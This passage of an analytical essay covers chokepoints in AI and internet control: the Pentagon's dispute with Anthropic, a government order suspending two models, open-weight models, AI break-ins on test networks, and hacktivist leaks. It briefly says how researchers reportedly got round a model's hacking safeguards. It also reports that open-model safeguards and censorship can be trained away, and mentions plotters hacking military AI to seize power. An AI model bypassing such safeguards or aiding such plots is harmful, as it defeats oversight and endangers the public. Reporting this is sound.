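| Machines for printing the finest chips | One | ASML |
| Manufacturing the most advanced chips | One dominant, two smaller | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel |
| Fast memory for AI chips | Three | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Designing AI chips | A handful | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei |
| Owning large amounts of compute | A handful | Five American companies with 71% |
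| Building frontier models | A handful | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few close behind |
| Publishing open-weight models | Many | Chinese companies lead, with others in the US and Europe |
| Running open-weight models | Very many | Anyone with suitable hardware |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that controls a model can still face pressure from its government over how the model is used. Anthropic let the US military use Claude for most national security work, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the timeline from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, directed his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February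 and demanded that the company accept the term by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

The two sides disagreed more than the word "lawful" suggests, because US law permits a good deal of surveillance. Patel says an agency can buy phone location records from a data broker without a warrant. If so, a language model could turn millions of those records into a file on each person. Anthropic's terms would probably have prohibited that, while a contract for any lawful use would have allowed it.

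On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Trump banned the company across the government, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. Amazon and Google, which supply most of Anthropic's compute, are both military contractors. If Hegseth's order to contractors had stood and had covered their compute deals with Anthropic, it could have cut the company off from the chips it runs on.

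Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts have disagreed. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in late August that the company had won in California. According to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that Claude was not a meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

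On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on the second law, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation reasonable after Anthropic refused to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The judges rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail.

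On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling would leave US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain and Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, but Axios expected the government to appeal.

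Hegseth's concern about reliability is serious. An army can't plan around software that its maker might restrict in the middle of a war, and many people would rather have an elected government than a company decide what soldiers may do. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that by buying from someone else, without trying to stop other firms from trading with Anthropic. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic.

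Anthropic's refusal therefore did little to limit what the Pentagon could do with AI, just as Google's withdrawal from Project Maven had done little in 2018. Anthropic says the refusal also cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and other companies have seen this. But Anthropic kept its terms and is still in business, partly because it could go to court.

### The order that switched off two models

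Three months after the Pentagon's designation, the Commerce Department showed that the government could also stop the public from using a model. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an export-control order covering the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

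Officials had apparently heard that researchers could get round Fable's safeguards and use its full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The government had given it only verbal evidence, and it was defending its own product, so its account may be incomplete. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

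*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the order was new because the department treated using a model over the internet as an export, even though nobody sends the model itself abroad. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the worry about foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person in the world. A customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order thrown out.

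On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5, which let Anthropic supply it to US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Anthropic said the department had lifted the controls (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce".

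Customers all over the world lost access to a product for nearly three weeks because of one letter to one company. By Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people had been using it. A government could cut off a model that a foreign opposition movement depended on in the same way, and the users would have no vote in that government's country and probably no standing in its courts.

### Licensing by request

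Ten days before that order, Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between the government and the companies releasing frontier models. It said that nothing in the relevant section authorised a mandatory licensing system. Within a week, Heath objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

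OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that favours fast technological development, cites the two episodes as proof that the order had created involuntary preapproval. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the approach a "shadow AI policy", made through separate interventions without clear rules.

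No law required OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen the government shut down its competitor's best models. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress calls this "de facto licensing". The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether companies that joined could share their models with other governments.

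His main worry is favouritism. Under secret rules, a president could name one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back a company's model while approving a rival's. Neither is known to have happened. The case for calling this licensing rests mainly on two episodes in one month, though they involved two of the three leading laboratories, and both laboratories complied. Forethought identifies exclusive access to the best models as one route to an AI-enabled coup, and a secret approval process would make that access easier to arrange.

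Conner wants the government to keep this power. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule them. That would make the power harder to use in secret.

### China's hold over its laboratories

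Chinese AI companies have much less room to refuse government demands. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values", and those whose chatbots could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment. A 2017 law requires every organisation to support state intelligence work when asked. In 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports, which would stop them from taking their knowledge abroad.

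Businesspeople also know what happened to Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant. In October 2020 he criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later the authorities stopped Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, and Ma almost disappeared from public view. A Chinese laboratory that refused to help with surveillance would have no realistic chance of beating its defence ministry in court, as Anthropic beat America's in California.

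China's government can back its laboratories and order companies to build models, but the country's weakness in chips limits what they can do. Huawei's AI chips come from a Chinese manufacturer that has no extreme ultraviolet machines, and the government can't force ASML to sell it any. The manufacturer has to use older equipment that makes advanced chips more slowly and with more defects.

### How far behind the open models are

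Chinese companies provide the main alternative to American models because they publish many of their best models as open weights. Nobody can switch off a copy someone has already downloaded. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, every customer lost it within hours, but a programmer running DeepSeek on an office server would have been unaffected.

The best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. A separate comparison, published in January 2026, found that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Both measurements are now about a year old.

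Such comparisons probably understate the gap. Developers sometimes tune their models to well-known tests, and a model that does well on them may still be less dependable in long, unfamiliar tasks. The figures also count only released models. If a company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, an open model that is three months behind the best released model is seven months behind the one the company's staff were using.

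The counterweight also depends on Beijing continuing to let Chinese companies publish their models' weights. If it told them to stop, existing copies would keep working but would not improve. After a year, a three-month gap would grow to 15 months unless someone else filled it. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and France's Mistral also publish open-weight models, which would soften the loss, but the American companies have generally kept their strongest models closed.

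### What it costs to run one

The largest open models don't fit on an ordinary computer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, while a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to run the model for many users at once. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars to buy, or about $210,000 a year to rent at $3 per chip per hour.

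That is a lot for one activist but not for a newspaper, a university or a large opposition group. Suppose such a server generates 2,000 tokens a second across all its users. Running constantly, it could give about 8,600 people 20,000 tokens each (roughly 15,000 English words) for about seven cents per person a day. Most people want help at similar times of day, so the real cost per person would be several times higher.

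Much smaller models will run on equipment that people already have. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model that needs 16 gigabytes of memory, so a good laptop can run it. Such a model makes more mistakes than a frontier model, but it works offline and leaves no record on a company's server. Someone in Iran who had downloaded one before the 88-day shutdown in 2026 could have used it throughout to translate, write code or get medical information.

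The police can find and seize a server, as they can a satellite terminal. A group that rents a server abroad avoids that but again depends on a cloud company and on a connection to it. A group can reduce the risk by keeping copies of the weights in several places, which costs little because a 500-gigabyte file fits on a cheap disk.

### Censorship inside the model

Chinese open models often avoid or distort subjects that the Chinese government censors. When DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, it commonly refused to discuss the Tiananmen massacre or repeated the official position on Taiwan. Part of this censorship came from filters in DeepSeek's own app, which don't apply when someone runs the model elsewhere. The rest came from training and stayed in the weights.

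Users can remove some of a model's censorship by retraining it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored by the Chinese government, and reported that the model reasoned as well as before. Retraining costs far less than building a model from scratch, but it removes only the censorship that somebody has thought to test for.

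In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported a less obvious problem with R1. Serious flaws appeared in 19% of the programs the model wrote, and in 27% when the request said that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong movement. CrowdStrike thought the flaws were more likely an accidental result of political training than deliberate. Either way, a Tibetan group that used R1 to write its own security tools might get less secure code than a bank would, and have no way to notice.

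This is one reason some American politicians want to keep Chinese models out. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned imports of AI technology from China, and critics thought it would make downloading DeepSeek a crime. Another bill that year would have stopped federal agencies from using Chinese models. Neither bill would have removed copies people already had.

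American law makes wider restrictions difficult. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Courts may treat publishing a model's weights as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers that question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme from the start. The larger obstacle is practical, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) therefore argues that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints.

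### Training across scattered computers

Independent engineers would depend much less on companies and governments if they could train strong models themselves, on computers spread around the world. The main difficulty is communication. In normal training, thousands of chips each process part of the text, calculate how the parameters should change, and combine their results before the next step. Combining the results takes a fraction of a second inside a data centre. For a model with 72 billion parameters at two bytes each, each exchange involves 144 gigabytes. An ordinary home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would take more than three hours to send that much data.

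Researchers have found ways to train a model across groups of computers that exchange far less data. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group trains alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its changes to the model. In tests, eight groups did about as well as with normal training while communicating 500 times less. Later methods also compress the changes before sending them.

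One of the largest such projects announced its results in March 2026. Participants in a project called Templar trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over the ordinary internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of the computing work is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

| Model | Year | Training operations (estimated) | Compared with Covenant-72B |
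|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.7 times |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 40 times |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1,000 times |

The scattered run used somewhat more computing power than GPT-3 did six years earlier and about a thousandth as much as Grok 4. Models from 2026 have probably widened the gap, given how fast the laboratories have been adding chips. The participants used data-centre chips rather than home computers, so even this project depended on Nvidia and on whoever rents out its chips.

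The gap between scattered and frontier training runs may shrink. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest scattered runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would narrow fourfold each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. But scattered runs started as tiny experiments, and such early growth rarely lasts. A run at Grok 4's scale would need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, which volunteers would have to provide or find someone to pay for.

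For now, independent groups get much more from adapting models that others have trained than from training their own. Perplexity made its version of R1 with a small team and modest computing power. It could do so only because DeepSeek had already paid to train R1 and released it for free.

### Who gains when everyone has the same model

Patel expects AI to spread widely, so he argues against relying on companies to refuse to help with mass surveillance. Even if every leading laboratory refused, an open-weight model could do the job about a year later, and a government could download it. He therefore looks to laws and shared norms against using AI this way. His argument against relying on refusals is even stronger for dictatorships, which can ignore laws and norms and don't need permission from Anthropic or OpenAI.

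Open models help people under such governments too. A journalist can use one to search leaked files without showing them to a company, and a programmer can use one to quickly adapt a tool for getting around censorship. People who favour open models argue that a world without them would be worse, because governments would still get capable AI and their citizens would not.

But two sides with the same model do not have equal power if one has more chips, because it can run more copies. If a ministry has 100,000 AI chips and an opposition group has a server with eight, the ministry can run 12,500 copies for each one the group runs. How much this advantage matters depends on the task. A programmer needs only one good disguise for forbidden traffic, which others can copy without running the model again, while a ministry that wants to read every message has to use computing power on each one. The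 group's single server may be enough for that kind of contest. The ministry's extra chips help it more where additional attempts keep improving the results, such as in research, tailoring propaganda to each reader, or looking for flaws in software.

Export controls on chips make it harder for a dictatorship to watch every camera, and they hardly affect an activist with a laptop. In a country the size of the United States, watching every camera would take about half a million chips on the earlier estimate, or around 2.5% of the world's stock if each chip equalled an H100. Restrictions on models hurt the activist more, because a government has more money, spies and computing power to get round them. Chip controls will become somewhat less effective as smaller models improve, and they never did much against face recognition, which can run on cheap processors inside the cameras.

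The strongest reason to restrict a model is that it could help almost anyone cause serious harm, as the US government feared Fable's hacking abilities would. A company that keeps its model closed can watch for misuse, block accounts and repair safeguards that fail. If the model is open, users can train the safeguards away, and nobody can recall the copies. Giving a dangerous model first to the people who maintain software and run power grids lets them fix flaws before attackers have the same help. Since open models trail closed ones by months, even a short delay before wider release can be useful.

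The monitoring can put people who have reasons to hide at risk. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. This helps it catch criminals, but it also leaves a dissident's questions on an American company's servers for a month, where a court might order their disclosure or a thief might steal them. Early access goes to organisations that a company or government already trusts, so volunteers who maintain a messaging app for Iranians or Russians would probably have to wait for the public release or use an open model.

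## Hacking and leaks against systems of control

Circumvention tools and encryption help people avoid a system of control, but skilled people can also attack the system itself by breaking into its computers or leaking its files from inside. An attack may expose what a state is doing, disrupt a service for hours or days, or permanently weaken the state's control. Only the last of these would support the argument that engineers could break the system, because a government that can repair its servers and wait out bad publicity is still in charge.

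### Snowden and the NSA

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents, and they published the first stories in June 2013. The documents showed that the agency was collecting records of who phoned whom across the United States and obtaining foreigners' messages from companies such as Google and Facebook. The US government charged Snowden with espionage, and Russia gave him asylum.

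In 2015 an appeals court found that the phone programme went beyond what the law allowed, and Congress stopped the NSA from collecting the records in bulk. The agency lost little, since the programme had helped detect only the one small donation that Ball describes. In 2018 and 2024, Congress renewed the law that allows the collection of foreigners' messages.

Engineers probably did more than Congress to limit the NSA's surveillance. Google encrypted the links between its data centres after the documents Snowden leaked showed that the NSA and its British partner were tapping them. In early 2014 the Firefox browser loaded under a third of pages over encrypted connections, and by 2020 it loaded about four-fifths that way. The leaks were only part of the reason, since free encryption certificates and pressure from browser makers also contributed. Tapping cables became much less useful, and no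 government has reversed that.

### Belarus

The Cyber Partisans are Belarusian hackers who organised in 2020 after Alexander Lukashenko claimed victory in a rigged presidential election. The Record's *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war* reports that peaceful protests failed and opposition members fled, hid or went to prison. The hackers kept going and raised enough from donors for some of them to quit their jobs.

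They copied a passport database that reportedly covers every citizen, and another with the work history of every police officer, The Record reports. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, they also took ten years of emergency calls, which identified people who had reported neighbours and co-workers for things like displaying the opposition's flag. DW's *Belarus hackers vow to overthrow regime* describes a register called "Street Riots", to which the Interior Ministry had added almost 39,000 people in one year, mostly for protesting.

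*Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (2023) reports that ByPol, an opposition group with inside knowledge of the regime, built a face recognition system from 10 million passport and licence photos stolen from the state. ByPol has used it to identify suspected spies and police officers filmed attacking protesters.

In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered in Belarus, the Cyber Partisans hacked the state railway. They demanded that the government release 50 sick political prisoners and that the troops leave. According to SecurityWeek, the attack disrupted some train schedules and stopped online ticket sales. The group said it had not meant to stop ticket sales and was trying to fix the problem. The hackers had reached the signalling system but left it alone for safety reasons. The government met neither demand, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, partly from Belarus.

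Belarus has since labelled the group a terrorist organisation, and Lukashenko began another term in 2025. The hackers had embarrassed his regime, but he freed 52 prisoners that September in return for the United States easing sanctions on the state airline.

The stolen files might still matter later. The group helped create Black Map, a collection of data on officials and police that its founders hope an international court could use as evidence. Officers who expect to face that court may hesitate before beating a protester, but those already in the files may fight harder to keep Lukashenko in power.

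### Iran's prisons, petrol stations and banks

In August 2021 a group calling itself Edalat-e Ali (Ali's Justice) published security camera footage of guards beating prisoners in Tehran's Evin prison. The head of Iran's prisons took responsibility and apologised, which was unusual, and the authorities opened cases against six guards. Former prisoners have continued to report abuse at Evin. The group later interrupted a state television broadcast and, in 2024, published a large collection of court files.

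In October 2021 another group, Predatory Sparrow, disabled the system that lets Iranians buy subsidised petrol with a card, and drivers queued at stations across the country. In June 2025, during the war with Israel, the group attacked Bank Sepah, a state bank, and destroyed about $90 million in cryptocurrency held by the exchange Nobitex. Predatory Sparrow presents itself as independent, but many security researchers link it to Israel.

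Iran's government restored the petrol system within days. In 2025 its spokeswoman cited the attacks on the bank and the exchange as reasons for restricting the internet. The government might well have cut the network anyway during a war, but the hackers gave it a justification that many frightened bank customers could accept.

### The Geedge leak

Geedge Networks is a Chinese company that sells internet filtering equipment. Many people call its chief scientist, Fang Binxing, the father of the Great Firewall. On 11 September 2025 hacktivists published more than 500 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages from Geedge and a partner research laboratory. Wu, in *Geedge & MESA Leak*, calls this the largest leak of internal documents in the Great Firewall's history. The leak showed that Geedge works for foreign governments and for governments in Chinese regions including Xinjiang,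 Jiangsu and Fujian.

Journalists and researchers, some from Amnesty International and the Tor Project, had already spent almost a year reading about 100,000 of Geedge's documents, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Geedge's foreign customers included Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. In Pakistan, it replaced the Western supplier Sandvine after Sandvine left, and reportedly reused some of its hardware. InterSecLab (2025) concluded that a government can now buy a finished filter like China's instead of spending years engineering one, and benefit from continuing Chinese research.

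That helps censors, but it also means that several countries depend on the same code. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) examines the leaked code, and others have extracted about 6.9 million web domains from the files. Developers of circumvention tools can now read how the filter recognises traffic, which they previously had to work out by trial and error. If they find a weakness that Geedge can't easily repair, one fix to Psiphon or Tor might help users in all the customer countries. Geedge can change the code, though, and its competitors can copy it. No customer is publicly known to have removed Geedge's equipment because of the leak.

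### What the known cases achieved

| Case | Exposure | Disruption | Lasting loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden, 2013 | Bulk surveillance by the NSA and its partners | Little | Partial: one programme ended and far more traffic is encrypted |
| Cyber Partisans, from 2020 | Police, informers and a register of protesters | Some trains and ticket sales | None visible |
| Edalat-e Ali, from 2021 | Beatings in Evin prison, court files | A television broadcast | None visible |
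| Predatory Sparrow, from 2021 | Little | Petrol sales, a bank and a crypto exchange | None visible |
| Geedge, 2025 | Products, customers and source code | None reported | None visible so far |

Only Snowden's leak clearly caused a state to lose some control permanently. He also had the most help, because American courts could rule against the NSA and large companies could encrypt their services without its permission. In Belarus, by contrast, a judge could do very little with the stolen police files.

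These cases are a poor sample of all attempts. Hackers rarely announce an attempt that failed, and police may prefer not to say whom they caught. Successes can stay hidden too, because a spy inside a ministry's network wants to remain there, and an official who removes a friend's name from a watch list has reason to keep it secret. Nobody can work out a success rate from the published cases. But a large and lasting loss of control would be hard to hide, since people would notice that blocked sites had opened or that arrests had stopped. Smaller losses, such as a blacklist that never works properly again, could easily escape notice.

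### AI and the cost of a break-in

All of these attacks happened before AI could break into a well-defended network by itself. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks on their own. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network of about 20 machines. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

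The institute then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, it reported that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

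| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, and the institute had expected it to hold much longer than it did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists reasons for caution: the models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. A real ministry may have staff who notice an intruder, but it may also have much worse security than Zero Energy, which followed many practices that experts recommend.

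So far, AI seems mainly to have made ordinary attacks cheaper. In late November Britain's cyber security agency reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers often used cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

### The PHP flaws and who heard first

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws that, under certain conditions, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in (PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026). An outside audit had raised one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it at the time and the developers couldn't agree on a safe fix.

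An AI review showed how dangerous the two PHP flaws were. According to Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, researchers at the security company Calif reported them on 11 August through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted hacking models. PHP's developers then gave the fix to large web hosts and software distributors before telling the public. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that this plan nearly failed at the end, when Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack and one distributor released the fix early.

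The feared wave of mass break-ins did not come, and Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, attributes this to early, secret warnings. But Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws four days before the patch came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Someone outside the group that received the warnings had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

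A large host could protect its customers on the first day, but a volunteer running an exiled newspaper's website on an old server had to hear the news, find the update and install it. Greig cites an estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get the update. Secret warnings favour only some governments, however, because they go to organisations that software makers know and trust, which are unlikely to include an Iranian or Belarusian ministry.

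### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

AI helps people repair software as well as attack it. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers run, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

Whether break-ins become easier depends on whether intruders or defenders improve more. Suppose a ministry's software has 100 usable flaws, and an intruder has a 2% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If the ministry repairs 90 of the flaws, the chance drops to 18%. If AI then makes the intruder ten times as likely to find each remaining flaw, the chance rises to 89%, about the same as before the repairs.

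The ministry does better than this if it has the same AI as the intruder and uses it first, because it will tend to fix the flaws the intruder would have found. That is why it matters so much that a few companies and governments get the best hacking abilities, and warnings such as December's about encryption, before anyone else.

These abilities, however, spread quickly. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. At that pace, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would become available for anyone to download between March and June 2027, though the institute warns that open models may not match the latest jumps on schedule. The important comparison for a state's security is between this delay and the time its staff take to install security fixes.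 A ministry that updates its systems within days would face intruders with outdated tools, but one that takes a year, as an office with old and incompatible databases easily might, would be vulnerable to anyone running an open model on a rented server.

A senior official at Britain's cyber security agency argued in September that defenders cannot yet let AI act as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An automated repair that breaks a payment system does harm, while an attacker whose program crashes can usually try again. PHP's developers had to repair seven more critical flaws in November, one of them because an October repair was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

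### Joined-up databases as targets

Governments that connect their databases to watch people more closely also let an intruder steal more at once. A thief who wanted a whole region's police files in China once had to break into each city's system, but now that cities share regional platforms, one break-in might be enough. In 2022 somebody offered to sell what they said were Shanghai police records on a billion people for ten bitcoins, then worth about $200,000. The records had apparently sat on the open internet for more than a year. Chinese censors blocked discussion of the leak, and the police went on using their systems.

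Such a leak can hurt the people under surveillance more than the state. The Shanghai files contained addresses, identity numbers and details of crimes that people had reported, all useful to blackmailers. The emergency calls leaked by the Cyber Partisans exposed informers, but most people who phone the police are reporting a burglary or a fire. Unlike a criminal, a hacker who wants to help a population has to decide which files to publish and which to withhold.

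Criminals and coup plotters need the same skills as people trying to open a secret police archive, and cheap AI may help them more. A thief needs access only long enough to copy the files or collect a ransom. Forethought describes plotters who might hack military AI to seize power, and they would need it to obey them or stay out of the way for perhaps a day or two. But a population trying to escape a system of control needs the system to stay broken while the state's technicians work every day to restore it.

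## Whether enough people use the tools

A few skilled people can break into a ministry, but a circumvention tool will change very little if only a few people use it. Others have to want what it offers, be able to afford it and dare to use it. In the best test of whether people living behind a filter want to see past it, most showed little interest.

### Free access for students in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this at two Beijing universities. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 students without mentioning censorship and set aside the 331 who already used a circumvention tool. They gave a random two-thirds of the rest free access to one for 18 months. The tool normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. The students knew that it recorded which foreign sites they visited.

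Of the 313 students who received only the circumvention tool, 55% activated it, while 86% of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated the account within a week. About a quarter of those who activated the tool then hardly used it, and fewer than 5% of the active users, about six students at most, read foreign news more than twice a week. The active users spent 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, more than half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. The researchers could not see whether the users read about politics there, but the users didn't browse more when there was more censored news.

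Another 650 students got the tool and some encouragement. For two months Chen and Yang sent them newsletters about foreign news outlets, with little effect. Over the next two months they ran four quizzes, each with a $2.50 prize, whose questions students could answer from the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition. Students who had activated the tool began reading the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and the habit lasted for the year after the prizes stopped. The newspaper's American subscribers spent only about 13 minutes a week on its website. When the free subscription to the tool ended, 23% of the encouraged group paid to renew it at a discount.

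Prizes worth at most $10 therefore did more to get students reading than a subscription worth $450. The students seem to have valued foreign news only after reading it for a while. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang concludes that "we need to tell people where to look", but the newsletters had already given the students that information.

Chen and Yang doubt that fear kept the students away, since such small prizes would hardly overcome it. Loyalty doesn't explain it either, because about 69% of the students said they did not completely trust the central government. But these were elite students, and China rarely bothered individual VPN users at the time, so the results are weak evidence about people who could go to prison for using one.

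The students who did start reading changed their views. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that they trusted the government 21% less and were 64% more likely to plan graduate study abroad, but were no more likely to protest. Leaving frees the students who go, but it may also suit a government that would rather not have its critics at home.

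The students passed on little of what they learned. If a student had read about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. At that rate, each informed student would need about eight contacts as close as a roommate (1 ÷ 0.127) to inform one more person on average, and with fewer the news would die out. Chen and Yang's model suggests that giving many more students free access would leave most of them uninformed, but that the news would eventually reach them all if every student also got the encouragement.

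### Censorship as friction

The political scientist Margaret Roberts explains why a filter can work even when people can get around it. In Farrell's interview *China is weaponizing online distraction*, she distinguishes censorship by fear, which threatens punishment, from "friction" and "flooding", which steer people elsewhere without making the censorship obvious. Friction makes information slower, more expensive or more annoying to get, and flooding buries it under other material.

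*Censored* (Roberts, 2018) compares friction to a tax and argues that the holes in China's filter help the government. Most people avoid the friction by reading something else, and the few who get through the filter stand out. According to Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, Chinese VPN users are mostly 35 or younger and tend to have degrees, speak fluent English and follow international politics. The government has good reason to watch such people.

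This makes the engineers' task harder. If a workaround is slow or stops working every few weeks, the censor can still keep most people away from blocked sites. In Beijing even a fast, free tool was not enough, probably because the students had grown up with Chinese websites that met most of their needs.

Friction works badly when a government suddenly takes away something people already use. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong. Roberts and William Hobbs, another political scientist, studied posts that users tagged with a location in mainland China. The number of people posting each day in their sample fell from about 6,400 to 3,400, so 53% kept posting, which they could do only with a circumvention tool. Overnight, the app VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. The Open Technology Fund points out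 that these users could have installed a VPN earlier but did so only after the block.

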